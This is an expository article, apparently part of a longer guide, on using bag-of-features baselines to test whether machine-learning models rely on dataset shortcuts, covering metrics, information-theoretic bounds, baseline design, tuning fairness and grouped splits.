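# Bag-of-features baselines as a check for shortcut learning

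## What the check asks

A bag-of-features baseline is a deliberately simple model that researchers train alongside a more complex one to find out how much of the complex model's score depends on its added complexity. The simple model uses only counts, such as how often each word occurs in a text, and ignores word order. If it scores nearly as well as a complex model whose developers say it uses structure, the complex model's score is weak evidence for their claim.

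In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained an ordinary classifier on word counts alone to identify functions with security flaws. On BigVul, a popular dataset for this task, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published system, but on another dataset, DiverseVul, it scored far below the best published system.

### Scores and terms

Those figures are F1 scores, used because accuracy, the share of items a model labels correctly, can be badly misleading. In BigVul, 95.5% of the functions are labeled "secure", so a program that always answers "secure" is 95.5% accurate but useless. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) and recall R (the share of deserving items that the model flags), or 2PR/(P + R). The always-secure program has an F1 of zero because it never flags anything. Another measure, AUROC, is the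 probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't change when only the mix of labels in the test set changes.

That mix, how often each label occurs in the data, is called the label prior. For BigVul, it is 95.5% secure and 4.5% vulnerable. A baseline that does no better than the label prior is getting no predictive information from the inputs.

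A structured predictor is a model that people credit with using how the parts of an input are arranged or related, not only which parts occur. One example is a vulnerability detector that follows values from one statement to the next through a function. A bag of features describes an input by how often each feature occurs in it and discards all arrangement, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same bag of words. Any model whose only input is the bag has to give those two sentences the same answer, however large it is and however long it trains. The bag is a useful control because a baseline built on it has no access to word order.

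In principle, a count-based model does best by predicting the most common label among the inputs that share each bag. Its accuracy is then that label's share of each group, averaged over all inputs, or E[max P(y | b)], where b is the bag, y is the label and the maximum is over labels. If a yes/no benchmark paired every item with a rearranged copy that had the opposite label, this limit would be 50%. In a real collection of documents, nearly every text has a unique bag, so nobody can calculate the limit from the data, and a trained baseline has to be used instead.

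The intended regularity is the relation between input and label that the makers of a task set out to test. For a classifier of chest X-rays, it is the relation between what pneumonia looks like in the lungs and the diagnosis. A shortcut is a different rule that predicts the label well on the benchmark but fails when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Combined with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, this was enough for reasonably good predictions, but not on scans from hospitals absent from the training data.

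A dataset artifact is a pattern, left by how people collected or labelled the data, that predicts the label. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found a blatant case in a widely used collection of real and fake news. All the real articles came from the Reuters newswire, and the name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier that uses only the "subject" field gets an F1 of 1.000 because the real and fake articles share no subject labels. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), an audit of truthfulness benchmarks for language models, describes artifacts as features that predict the label but are irrelevant to the competency being tested.

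An artifact is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a rule that a model may or may not follow. The two don't always occur together. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass instead of cows is using a shortcut that results as much from where cows live as from careless data collection.

### The steps

1. Name the structure that the model is said to use, such as word order, the shape of an object or the edges of a graph.
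2. Build a model that cannot use it, usually by removing it from the input.
3. Train both models on the same data.
4. Compare their scores on the same test items. The structured predictor's score minus the baseline's is the gap.

The baseline's score shows how much of the benchmark a model can solve without that structure. On BigVul the baseline scores 0.86 and the model scores 0.10 higher, a gap that could come from the structure of code or from any other difference between the two systems. The 0.86 is a lower bound, since a better classifier on the same counts might score higher. It is easy to be too vague when naming the structure. "The model understands code", for example, doesn't identify anything specific to leave out of the baseline.

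The reasoning behind the check is older than machine learning. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have very crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication, so it is more an anecdote than a result. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues apply this rule to machine learning and recommend testing baselines that don't use the intended features, since such baselines can be surprisingly strong. Testing a bag-of-features baseline goes slightly further than Morgan's rule, because it involves building the lower process and measuring how well it performs.

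### Why an ordinary test set does not expose a shortcut

A test set of unseen examples from the same source as the training data catches memorisation but not shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that score well on the usual benchmarks but fail under harder tests, such as use in the real world. They reach that definition by elimination. Of all the rules that map inputs to labels, only some fit the training data. Some of those also work on new examples from the same source, which excludes rules that merely memorised. Shortcuts are the remaining rules that fail when the data change systematically, while the intended rule keeps working.

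Their toy experiment shows the difficulty. A small neural network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data indicated which rule the experimenters intended. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the experimenters broke the link between location and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been going by location.

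Most benchmarks let a model score well by relying on a shortcut. Their makers split one pool of examples at random, often 80% for training and 20% for testing, so any cue that accompanies the label in the training set accompanies it just as often in the test set. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on the detection of fake news and sarcasm, concludes that this standard evaluation cannot detect shortcut learning.

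Verma formalizes the problem for fake news by treating each document as a pair (s, c), where c is the content that bears on whether the story is true and s is the publisher's signature, meaning its house style, formatting and editorial habits. The corpus took its real and fake articles from different publishers, so the mutual information I(s; y), which measures how much s reveals about the label y, is far higher in the benchmark than among news articles at large. Training only reduces error on the benchmark, so if s is easier to extract than c, the learned rule will rely on s and still score well on a test set from the same pool.

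Verma trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on some topics from the corpus. It reached an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles about those topics, but 0.689 on articles about other topics with the same mix of labels. A simpler linear classifier on word counts fell from 0.99 to 0.81 under the same change of topic when the mix of labels also changed. Its F1 returned to 0.94 once Verma restored the original mix, so most of the drop came from the changed mix and a decision threshold that no longer suited it. Verma also tested the models on LIAR, an independent collection of short political claims, where they ranked true and false claims barely better than chance (AUROC 0.54 to 0.57). Verma calls this the decisive test, but it is probably less decisive than that. A model trained on news articles of around 400 words could do badly on short claims whatever it learned, so the change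 of topic within one corpus is the cleaner comparison.

The bag-of-features check normally runs on the ordinary test set, so it can show only that a rule that ignores how the features are arranged does well there. To count as a shortcut, the rule must also fail on other data, and finding out whether it does requires testing it on that data.

### Three questions that often run together

By itself, the check shows only whether the dataset can be solved using feature counts. Separate evidence is needed for each of two claims that people often infer from the result: that a particular model solves the dataset using counts, and that using counts is illegitimate.

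Equal scores don't establish how a model works. Suppose a structured predictor and a count-based baseline both get 90% of 1,000 yes/no items right. They may be wrong on the same 100 items, or on two entirely different sets of 100, in which case they disagree on 200 items. Even if they agreed on every item, they could reach the same answers in different ways, as with the stars and moons, where shape and location always indicated the same answer until someone separated the two.

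*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) examines datasets and models separately. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to solve simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from his handler.) To test the datasets, the researchers took nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks for language models and trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from surface features of the question, mostly counts of single words and adjacent word pairs. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy), where 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy. Kappa was above 0.2, the paper's threshold for a small but detectable agreement, on nine of the nineteen benchmarks, and above 0.6 on a few.

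To analyze the language models, the researchers split the test items into those the simple classifier got right and those it got wrong, then compared how forty-four models did on each group. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifier got right, as one would expect if the models relied on the same cues. The researchers rightly call this evidence inconclusive, because those items might simply be easier, in which case a model with the real ability would also do better on them.

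Other writers conflate the two claims. In the introduction to their paper, Risse and colleagues state that vulnerability detectors get their high scores by relying on spurious features. In their results section, they are more cautious and concede that they did not prove this. They also have a second argument. They examined 151 functions that really were vulnerable and judged that none could be identified as vulnerable without information from elsewhere in the program. If the input doesn't contain the answer, a model that gets it right must be using something else. This is evidence against the claim that the detectors find flaws, but it doesn't establish that they rely on word counts. A function that never checks the size of its input may be more likely to be vulnerable than one that does, even if only the rest of the program can show whether it is, and a model could learn this from the arrangement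 of the code.

Benjamin Heinzerling made a similar leap in 2019, in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*. He recommended shuffling the words of the input, and wrote that if a bag of words gives similar results on a task that requires sequential reasoning, the dataset contains cues that bypass this reasoning and the model has not learned it. The conclusion about the dataset follows, but the one about the model depends on which model is given the shuffled text. If the same trained model keeps its score on shuffled text, its score on those items depends little on word order. If a separate model trained on bags of words does well, the original model might still be using word order.

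When a baseline does well, it is reasonable to worry that the structured predictor may also rely on a shortcut. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of image models, summarises earlier experiments in which neural networks relied on simple spurious features even when more informative ones were present, because the informative ones were harder to learn. A strong baseline is therefore a good reason to test the structured predictor directly, which requires interventions on its inputs or new test data.

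Whether it is legitimate for a model to rely on word counts depends on the purpose of the task. Word counts are a reasonable way to sort news articles by topic, so a model that only ties with a bag-of-words baseline on that task is no cause for concern. The same tie would be alarming if the task were to judge whether the articles are true. The usual statistical test, whether a correlation is causal, doesn't determine whether relying on it is legitimate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Brightness at night doesn't cause the tide, since the phase of the moon drives both, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might continue to do reasonably well.

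Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers gave causation as a reason. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that the cue is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it does harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). A paper could give several reasons. All of them apply to the hospital token in the X-rays, which is perhaps why it is cited so often. In other cases, only some apply. For example, a texture in a medical scan might predict disease in every hospital even though no radiologist notices it. That correlation generalises, but a human would not use it. Papers that object to poor generalisation also rarely specify which new data they mean, and no rule holds on all possible data. Anyone who calls a count-based solution illegitimate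 therefore has to say what the model is for and where it will have to work.

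## Choosing what the baseline may see

The baseline receives a description φ(x) of each input x instead of x itself. For a bag of words, φ(x) is the list of word counts. The description should discard the structure the model supposedly uses and keep everything else. If φ keeps part of that structure, a high baseline score doesn't show that the benchmark can be solved without it. If φ also discards other useful information, the model can outscore the baseline by using that information rather than the structure.

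A simple test for blindness is whether two inputs that differ only in the claimed structure have the same φ. If the claim is about word order, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" must come out identical, and as word counts they do. The test is worth running on the actual code, because implementation details can let order in. Written as proper sentences, "Dog bites man." and "Man bites dog." capitalize different words, so a program that treats "Dog" and "dog" as different words will give them different counts, and the capital reveals which word came first. Truncation also leaks order, because if the code keeps only the first 500 words of a document, the order of the words determines which ones it counts. Shuffling real documents and recomputing the features exposes the truncation leak. It misses the capitalization leak, because a shuffled "Dog" keeps its capital, so a few hand-written pairs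 are useful too.

The other half of the rule is that φ should keep everything else, so two inputs with the same φ should differ only in the claimed structure. Word counts pass this test because any two texts with the same counts differ only in word order. A list of which words occur, without the counts, fails because it also discards repetition. Outside text, this half of the rule is often impossible to satisfy exactly. Scrambling the pieces of an image, for example, destroys the shapes in it but also creates new edges where the pieces meet. In such cases, whoever runs the check should say what else φ changed.

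### A small example

Suppose every input contains the tokens A and B exactly once each. The label is positive if A comes before B and negative otherwise, and half the inputs are positive. A third token, C, is irrelevant to the rule, but by an accident of data collection it appears at a random position in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives.

| Baseline | What φ(x) contains | With C | If C never appears |
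|---|---|---|---|
| Label prior | nothing | 50% (1 bit) | 50% (1 bit) |
| Length | number of tokens | 80% (0.722 bits) | 50% (1 bit) |
| Bag | counts of A, B and C | 80% (0.722 bits) | 50% (1 bit) |
| Adjacent pairs | counts of pairs such as "A B" | 100% (0 bits) | 100% (0 bits) |
| Order rule | the whole input | 100% (0 bits) | 100% (0 bits) |

The percentages are the best possible accuracy for each description. Every input contains one A and one B, so C is the only feature in the bag that helps predict the class. Because the classes are balanced, 80% of the inputs with C are positive and 80% of those without it are negative. The best rule is therefore to answer "positive" when C appears and "negative" otherwise.

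The bits measure the remaining uncertainty about the label, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. Once the bag is known, one label has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

### Baselines that ignore the input

The baseline with the least information uses only the label prior, so it gives the same answer, or the same odds, for every item. Its score depends heavily on the metric. Let p₁, p₂, … be the share of items with each label.

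- **Accuracy.** Always giving the most common label scores max p. Guessing at random in proportion to the prior scores Σp², since the guess is label k with probability pₖ and is then right with probability pₖ. This is never higher than max p.
- **Log loss.** This is the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to the correct label. Predicting the prior every time gives H(Y) = −Σp log₂ p, the entropy of the labels.
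- **F1.** Always answering "positive" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of positives, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

When one class is nine times as common as the other, guessing at random in proportion to class frequency is right 82% of the time, as Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026) point out in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*. Always guessing the more common class is right 90% of the time. They pooled 86 accuracy figures from 20 studies that used machine learning to classify satellite images and similar data, then tested which of fourteen study features explained the differences. Only the share of the most common class did, and it accounted for 61% of the variation between studies. So if one study reports 95% accuracy and another 85%, the first may simply have had a more imbalanced dataset.

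A detector that ignores its input can still get a high F1 if positives are common. In the A-before-B example, always answering "positive" gets an F1 of 0.667, so a model with an F1 of 0.70 on a balanced benchmark has learned very little. On BigVul, where 4.5% of functions are vulnerable, flagging everything gets only 0.086. If a fraction p of items are positive, flagging items at random with probability q gets an F1 of about 2pq/(p + q) on a large test set. This rises with q, so a detector that ignores its input gets its best F1 by flagging everything.

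A constant baseline, which predicts the same label for every input, should always be scored with the same metric as the model it is compared with. When there are many labels, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for each label. A constant baseline gets zero on every label except the one it predicts, so with K labels its macro F1 can't exceed 1/K. *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026), a study of protein language models, included a baseline that always predicts the most common label in the training set. This baseline had moderate accuracy on tasks with very uneven labels, but its macro F1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.49 across all tasks.

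### From metadata to word counts

The next baseline uses facts about an item other than its content, such as its length, date or source. It can be as simple as logistic regression on a few columns. This baseline exposes artifacts like the "subject" field in Verma's news corpus.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a good example of why the baseline is worth running. The benchmark has 784 factual questions, and one task is to predict whether a question is about something that happened after a language model's training data ended. Always giving the more common answer is right 62.2% of the time. A classifier that uses a few numerical features of the question is right 95.2% of the time, because nearly every question about later events names a year. A complicated model that got 90% would look impressive compared with always giving the more common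 answer, but it would do worse than this simple classifier.

**Frequency tables.** A frequency table sorts the training items into cells by category and predicts from the labels in each cell. On a benchmark of relations between objects in photographs (discussed in a later section), the cell might be the pair "man, horse" and the label "riding". The table never uses the image beyond the two category names. For a pair of categories (a, b), it estimates

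P(y | a, b) = (n_aby + α) / (n_ab + αK)

where n_ab is the number of training items in the cell, n_aby is the number of those with label y, K is the number of possible labels and α is a small constant. If 60 of 100 training pairs have the label "riding", K is 50 and α is 0.1, the estimate is 60.1/105 = 0.572.

The constant α smooths the estimates by adding a fraction of an imaginary example of every label to each cell. Without smoothing, a label that never occurred in a cell would get a probability of zero, and a single test item in that cell with that label would make the log loss infinite. Smoothing doesn't change which label is most probable in a cell, so it doesn't affect accuracy there, but it can change the probabilities a lot. With α = 1, the estimate above would fall to 0.407. For a pair that never occurs in training, the formula gives every label the same probability, 1/K. Falling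 back on the counts for a or b alone, or on the label prior, is usually better, because uniform probabilities make the baseline needlessly weak on the items that matter for claims about new combinations.

**Histograms.** Since almost every text has its own bag of words, a baseline for word counts has to pool evidence across texts. Naive Bayes picks the label with the highest score

log P(y) + Σ n_w log P(w | y)

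where n_w is how often word w occurs in the text and P(w | y) is its smoothed share of all the words in training texts with label y. It treats every word as an independent piece of evidence. In the A-before-B example it gets the full 80% accuracy, but its probabilities are wrong. When C is present, it gives "positive" a probability of about 0.66 instead of 0.80. Positives are longer on average, so A and B make up a smaller share of their tokens, and naive Bayes counts A and B as evidence for the negative label even though every input contains both. Its log loss is 0.81 bits, when the bag allows 0.722.

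Logistic regression avoids this by learning a weight for each word. It multiplies the weights by the counts and adds them to a constant to get the log-odds of the positive label. A constant of −1.39 and a weight of 2.77 on C give 20% without C and 80% with it. But logistic regression can't represent every rule about counts. For example, no set of weights works if the label is positive when exactly one of two words occurs, because a word's contribution is the same whatever else is in the text. Decision trees can learn such rules. A weak score may therefore reflect the classifier and not the description, so it makes sense to try more than one classifier. The next section covers how much tuning to allow.

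TF-IDF rescales the counts before the classifier gets them. In its basic form, it multiplies each count n_w by log(N/d_w), where N is the number of documents and d_w is the number that contain w. A word that appears in every document gets a weight of log 1 = 0. In the example, this removes A and B and leaves only C. TF-IDF is still a bag of features, since shuffling a document's words doesn't change its values.

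### Descriptions that keep some order

An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words. Counts of n-grams keep the order of the words within each n-gram, so they aren't a pure bag of features. Similarly, counts of small image patches discard each patch's position in the picture but keep the arrangement of pixels within it.

Short groups of words can preserve a surprising amount of the useful information in word order. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained language models on Wikipedia text in which they had altered a stretch of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and measured how much the altered stretch still helped to predict the words after it. For words 256 to 512 tokens further on, shuffling all the words in the stretch, which leaves a true bag of words, removed 84% of the stretch's benefit. Cutting the stretch into groups of three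 words and shuffling the groups removed only 50%. For closer words, the figures were 41% and 31%.

They trained a new model for each alteration, as a baseline requires. A model trained on unshuffled text may do badly on shuffled text simply because it is unfamiliar, even if the model never used the original order.

N-grams are sometimes the right choice. If the claim is that a model uses grammar that spans a whole sentence, φ should keep counts of adjacent word pairs, since the claim isn't about them. If the claim is about the order of sentences, φ can keep every sentence intact. O'Connor and Andreas also shuffled whole sentences, which removed only 14% of the benefit at long range and 17% for the closer words. The blindness test still applies in each case, using pairs of inputs that differ only in the kind of order the claim is about.

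Partial-input baselines use a different φ, which withholds one part of the input and leaves the rest in order. For example, a hypothesis-only model receives only one sentence of a pair. These baselines suit claims that a model combines two inputs, and φ must then give the same output for any two items that differ only in the withheld part. They have no fixed place in a ranking of baselines from least to most informed. The word counts of both sentences and the full text of one sentence each contain information the other lacks, so either could score higher.

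### The value of the structure

When one description can be computed from another, the two do have a fixed order. The uncertainty about the label satisfies

H(Y) ≥ H(Y | φ(X)) ≥ H(Y | X)

where H(Y | φ(X)) is what remains after seeing the description and H(Y | X) is what remains after seeing the whole input. The first inequality holds because extra information can't hurt an ideal predictor, who is free to ignore it. The second follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, by which computing something from X can't add information about Y that X didn't already contain. In the example, the three values are 1, 0.722 and 0 bits.

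The second difference is the value of the structure:

I(Y; X | φ(X)) = H(Y | φ(X)) − H(Y | X)

This is the information the full input gives about the label beyond what the description gives. It is 0.722 bits in the example and 1 bit if C never appears. It can be called the "value of the structure" only if φ keeps everything else, since otherwise it also includes the value of whatever else φ discarded.

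The value is also a property of the data, not of any model. In the example, order determines the label whether or not C is present, so a model that uses order and ignores C learns the full bit. The formula still gives order a value of only 0.722 bits, because the bag could have supplied the other 0.278. A model can therefore rely entirely on a structure whose value is low.

Accuracy follows the same ordering for ideal predictors but may not reflect the full difference. Suppose 90% of items are negative, and a feature splits them into two equal groups in which 95% and 85% are negative. The best prediction is "negative" for both groups, so accuracy stays at 90%, but the best achievable log loss falls from 0.469 to 0.448 bits.

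None of these entropies can be calculated exactly for real text or images. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that mutual information, the quantity I above, is generally hard to compute or even estimate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a practical substitute in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They choose a family of models, V, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average log loss that any model in V can achieve. The information that V can use is then the amount by which having the input reduces this loss.

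Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a short procedure. They train one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on blank inputs, then subtract the two log losses on held-out items. Training a third copy on φ(x) shows how much of the information φ(x) keeps. They did this with BERT, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a benchmark where the task is to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The full input gave BERT between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of information on average, depending on the correct label. Shuffling the words reduced that by 0.06 to 0.09 bits. Word order gave BERT almost no information here, though it plainly matters to whether one sentence implies another. Shuffled text is also less familiar to BERT, which was trained on ordinary text, so if anything the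 experiment overstates how much order matters to the model.

The method also works with narrower descriptions. On a hate speech dataset, the full text gave BERT 0.724 bits. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the original amount.

### Why trained models can break the order

The inequalities are about ideal predictors. A trained baseline can beat a model that receives strictly more information, and it happens for several reasons.

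The description of the input may itself make information easier for the model to use. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. In principle an encrypted message contains everything that the plain text does, but a language classifier can use only the plain text. Decrypting the message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it adds a great deal of usable information. Discarding things can help in the same way. When O'Connor and Andreas deleted all the words except nouns from the distant context, their models' long-range predictions got slightly better. A bag of words can likewise beat a sequence model by giving the classifier the relevant counts directly, so the result is little evidence about whether order is informative.

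Another reason is that training data are finite. Suppose only five training inputs in the example contain C. There is a 6% chance that most of those five are negative, in which case the bag baseline learns to answer "negative" when C appears. It then gets only 50% on the test set, no better than the label prior, even if it correctly learns to answer "negative" for inputs without C. Each added feature can cause another such mistake, and enough mistakes can make a baseline with a richer description less accurate than one with a simpler description. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimated information. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more flexible families of models.

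Kazei's baselines show the ordering both holding and failing. The task is to predict, from the question alone, whether a small language model will answer it correctly. On all 784 questions, accuracy rises as the description gets richer:

| Baseline | All 784 questions | 153 obscure questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| TF-IDF | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| Numerical text features | 77.3% | 83.0% |
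| Text features and subject area | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Text features, subject area and expected difficulty | 80.0% | 81.1% |

On the 153 obscure questions, adding the subject area lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. That is about three questions, so it is probably noise. A difference this small is weak evidence that the subject area makes predictions worse, and it would be equally weak evidence in favor of a structured predictor that won by the same amount. Kazei deals with this sensibly by comparing the model under study with whichever baseline scores highest.

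Overfitting is a third cause, and log loss is especially sensitive to it. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak, but the estimated usable information was at its lowest, because the probability that models assign to correct answers falls long before their predictions become wrong. Anyone comparing log losses should therefore stop training each model at its own best point on validation data.

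A larger family of models can't have a higher ideal log loss than a smaller family inside it, but the gap between them is still hard to interpret when the learners differ. If the baseline is logistic regression on word counts and the structured predictor is a large neural network, the gap includes the benefit of the better learner as well as that of the structure. Training the same network on shuffled text isolates the benefit of structure better, but it takes more compute and may produce a weaker baseline than logistic regression. Running both and using the stronger one is reasonable.

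A further problem arises when the structured predictor doesn't receive everything in φ(x). *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a neural network's internal activations. Suppose the activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, like "run", which can be a noun or a verb. A baseline that receives only the word will score higher overall than the probe, because most words are unambiguous. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's then gives a negative result, even though the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

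Hewitt and colleagues solve this by training one probe on the baseline's features alone and another on those features together with the activations, then subtracting the second probe's loss from the first's. The result estimates H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R), where Y is the label, B is the baseline's features and R is the activations. When they applied this method to ELMo, an older language model, the gap in part-of-speech information between its two upper layers fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02. The method is also useful for a graph or code model that receives the structure but not the raw features.

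### How the choice goes wrong

**Counts leak length.** In the example, inputs with C have three tokens and inputs without it have two, so the number of tokens alone gets 80%, the same as the whole bag. Dividing the counts by the total doesn't hide the length, because A's share is a third in the longer inputs and a half in the shorter ones. This is harmless if the claim is only about order, since φ should keep length. It is a problem if someone attributes the bag's score to vocabulary. A benchmark designer who replaced every C with a blank token would leave the length shortcut intact. Adding a neutral token to every input without C would equalize the lengths and reduce the length baseline to 50%, but the bag would stay at 80%. Running a length-only baseline beside the bag is the easiest way to find out whether length or vocabulary is responsible for the score.

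**N-grams restore order.** In the example, a baseline that counts adjacent pairs scores 100%, the same as the order rule. Anyone who called that baseline a bag of words would conclude that order was unnecessary, when the whole task is about order. The simple classifiers that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained on nineteen benchmarks also counted adjacent word pairs as well as single words, so their scores reflect what surface features can do, rather than vocabulary alone.

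**A feature contains the label.** Kazei's richest baseline includes each question's category, one of which is "post-cutoff". When the task is to predict whether a question is about later events, that category is the answer, so the baseline gets 100%. Kazei reports the figure but leaves it out of the comparison. Other cases are easier to miss, such as a source field that the annotators filled in after deciding on the label. A field belongs in the baseline if it would be available when the model is in use, but not if it exists only because someone already knew the answer.

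**The baseline is too blind.** Suppose someone wants to show that a model uses order and compares it with a baseline that receives only the count of A. That count is always one, so the baseline gets 50%. It passes the blindness test, as any constant would. But a classifier that only checks for C gets 80%, so a model can beat this baseline by 30 points without using order.

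## Making the comparison fair

Even with a well-chosen φ, the gap between the baseline and the structured predictor is misleading if the two are trained, tuned or evaluated differently. Both need the same training labels, the same split into training, validation and test items, the same evaluation metric, and a comparable amount of tuning. Researchers have to choose settings on the validation items, because choosing them on the test items inflates the score.

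An unfair comparison can favor either model. Leaving the baseline untuned makes the structured predictor look better than it should. But a baseline that exploits overlap between the training and test data can appear to match a structured predictor that is actually better, and people may then dismiss a model that does use structure.

### Tuning

The best-documented cases of neglected baselines come from recommender systems. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of 7. They then tuned several simple methods, trying 35 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. Six of the 7 neural models often lost to these methods, and the seventh beat them but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

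One of the six, CMN, outscored every baseline in its developers' paper. They included a nearest-neighbor method, which recommends items similar to those a user already has, but they left out a standard correction for items with little data and didn't say how they tuned the method. After tuning, the nearest-neighbor method put the right item in its top five 81.2% of the time on one dataset, compared with 80.7% for CMN. On another dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded 54.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% for CMN. The original paper didn't include this popularity baseline, which is the recommender equivalent of the label prior.

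*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to 12 reproducible neural models and found that simple methods could beat 11 of them. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) found the same problem in five newer models that try to infer what a user intends to do. At least one traditional method beat each of them after 35 to 50 tries at tuning.

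Using the same settings for every model can make a comparison unfair, because the best settings may differ between models. The developers of KGIN, one of the five, described each user and item with 64 numbers in every model they compared, "for a fair comparison". Shehzad and colleagues object that the best size differs between models, so a fixed size can handicap some of them badly. The same concern applies to simpler classifiers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with a baseline on word counts. Both are logistic regressions trained on the same eight folds, which is good practice. But both also use C = 1, where C controls how strongly training discourages large weights. The effect of C depends on the scale of the features, so the best value for word counts may be poor for activations.

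Bad settings can also lower the structured predictor's score. Another of the five recommenders, DGCF, had a published recall of 0.179 on one dataset, meaning that its top 20 recommendations contained 17.9% of the items they should have. When Shehzad and colleagues ran the developers' code with the supplied settings, recall was 0.133. Settings that other researchers had found raised it to 0.173. The best simple method scored 0.183, so it led DGCF by five percentage points with the supplied settings and by one point with the better ones.

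Equal effort is hard to define. Thirty-five tries cover a nearest-neighbor method with three settings fairly well and a network with a dozen settings poorly. The number of tries on each side is worth reporting, along with whether the best validation score was still rising when the search stopped. (A later section covers a study that gave graph networks equal tuning.)

It also helps to try several baselines. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined plain word counts or TF-IDF with two kinds of classifier and reported the best combination. But picking the best of several models on the test items tends to overstate that model's accuracy, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Kazei's comparison with the strongest baseline, for example, uses the probe's peak score. Suppose 20 layers and 4 baselines all have a true accuracy of 80%, and someone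 picks the best layer and the best baseline on the same 784 test questions. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 82.7% on average and the best baseline about 81.5%, a gap of 1.2 points between equally accurate models. Scores of neighboring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect, but choosing the layer on validation data removes it.

In *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026) found a study that had tuned its models on the data it used to evaluate them. The models use data from similar people to predict whether an office worker wants the room cooler, warmer or unchanged. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the leak by using the software's default settings instead of tuning, but their replication may therefore understate what properly tuned models can do.

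### Leaks and grouped splits

A random split often puts closely related items in both the training and test sets. If a test document is a near-copy of a training document, a word-count classifier can get it right by matching the two. Suppose 30% of test items have such copies and both models get all of those right. On the rest, the baseline gets 70% right and the structured predictor 90%. Their overall scores are then 79% and 93%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. In general, if a share d of the test items have copies and both models get them all right, the gap is multiplied by 1 − d. It shrinks further if only the baseline gains from the copies.

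Items can be related without being copies, as when two texts by one author share favorite words or two files from one software project share names. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (Medeiros, Silva and Miranda, 2026) used word counts to detect flaky tests, which are automated software tests that can both pass and fail on unchanged code. Its best classifier had an F1 of 0.86 when tests from the same project could appear in both training and test data, but averaged 0.71 when each project was held out in turn. A structured predictor with an F1 of 0.80 in both settings would lose to it by 6 points in the first and beat it by 9 in the second. The average is quite noisy, because scores on single projects ranged from 0.20 to 0.91 and about half of the 15 projects have three or fewer flaky tests.

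A grouped split prevents this kind of leak by keeping related items together:

1. Choose the group according to what will be new when the model is in use, such as the author, the project or the patient. (A later section describes a test that groups books by author.)
2. Search for near-duplicates and merge any groups that share them. If A nearly matches B and B nearly matches C, all three belong together.
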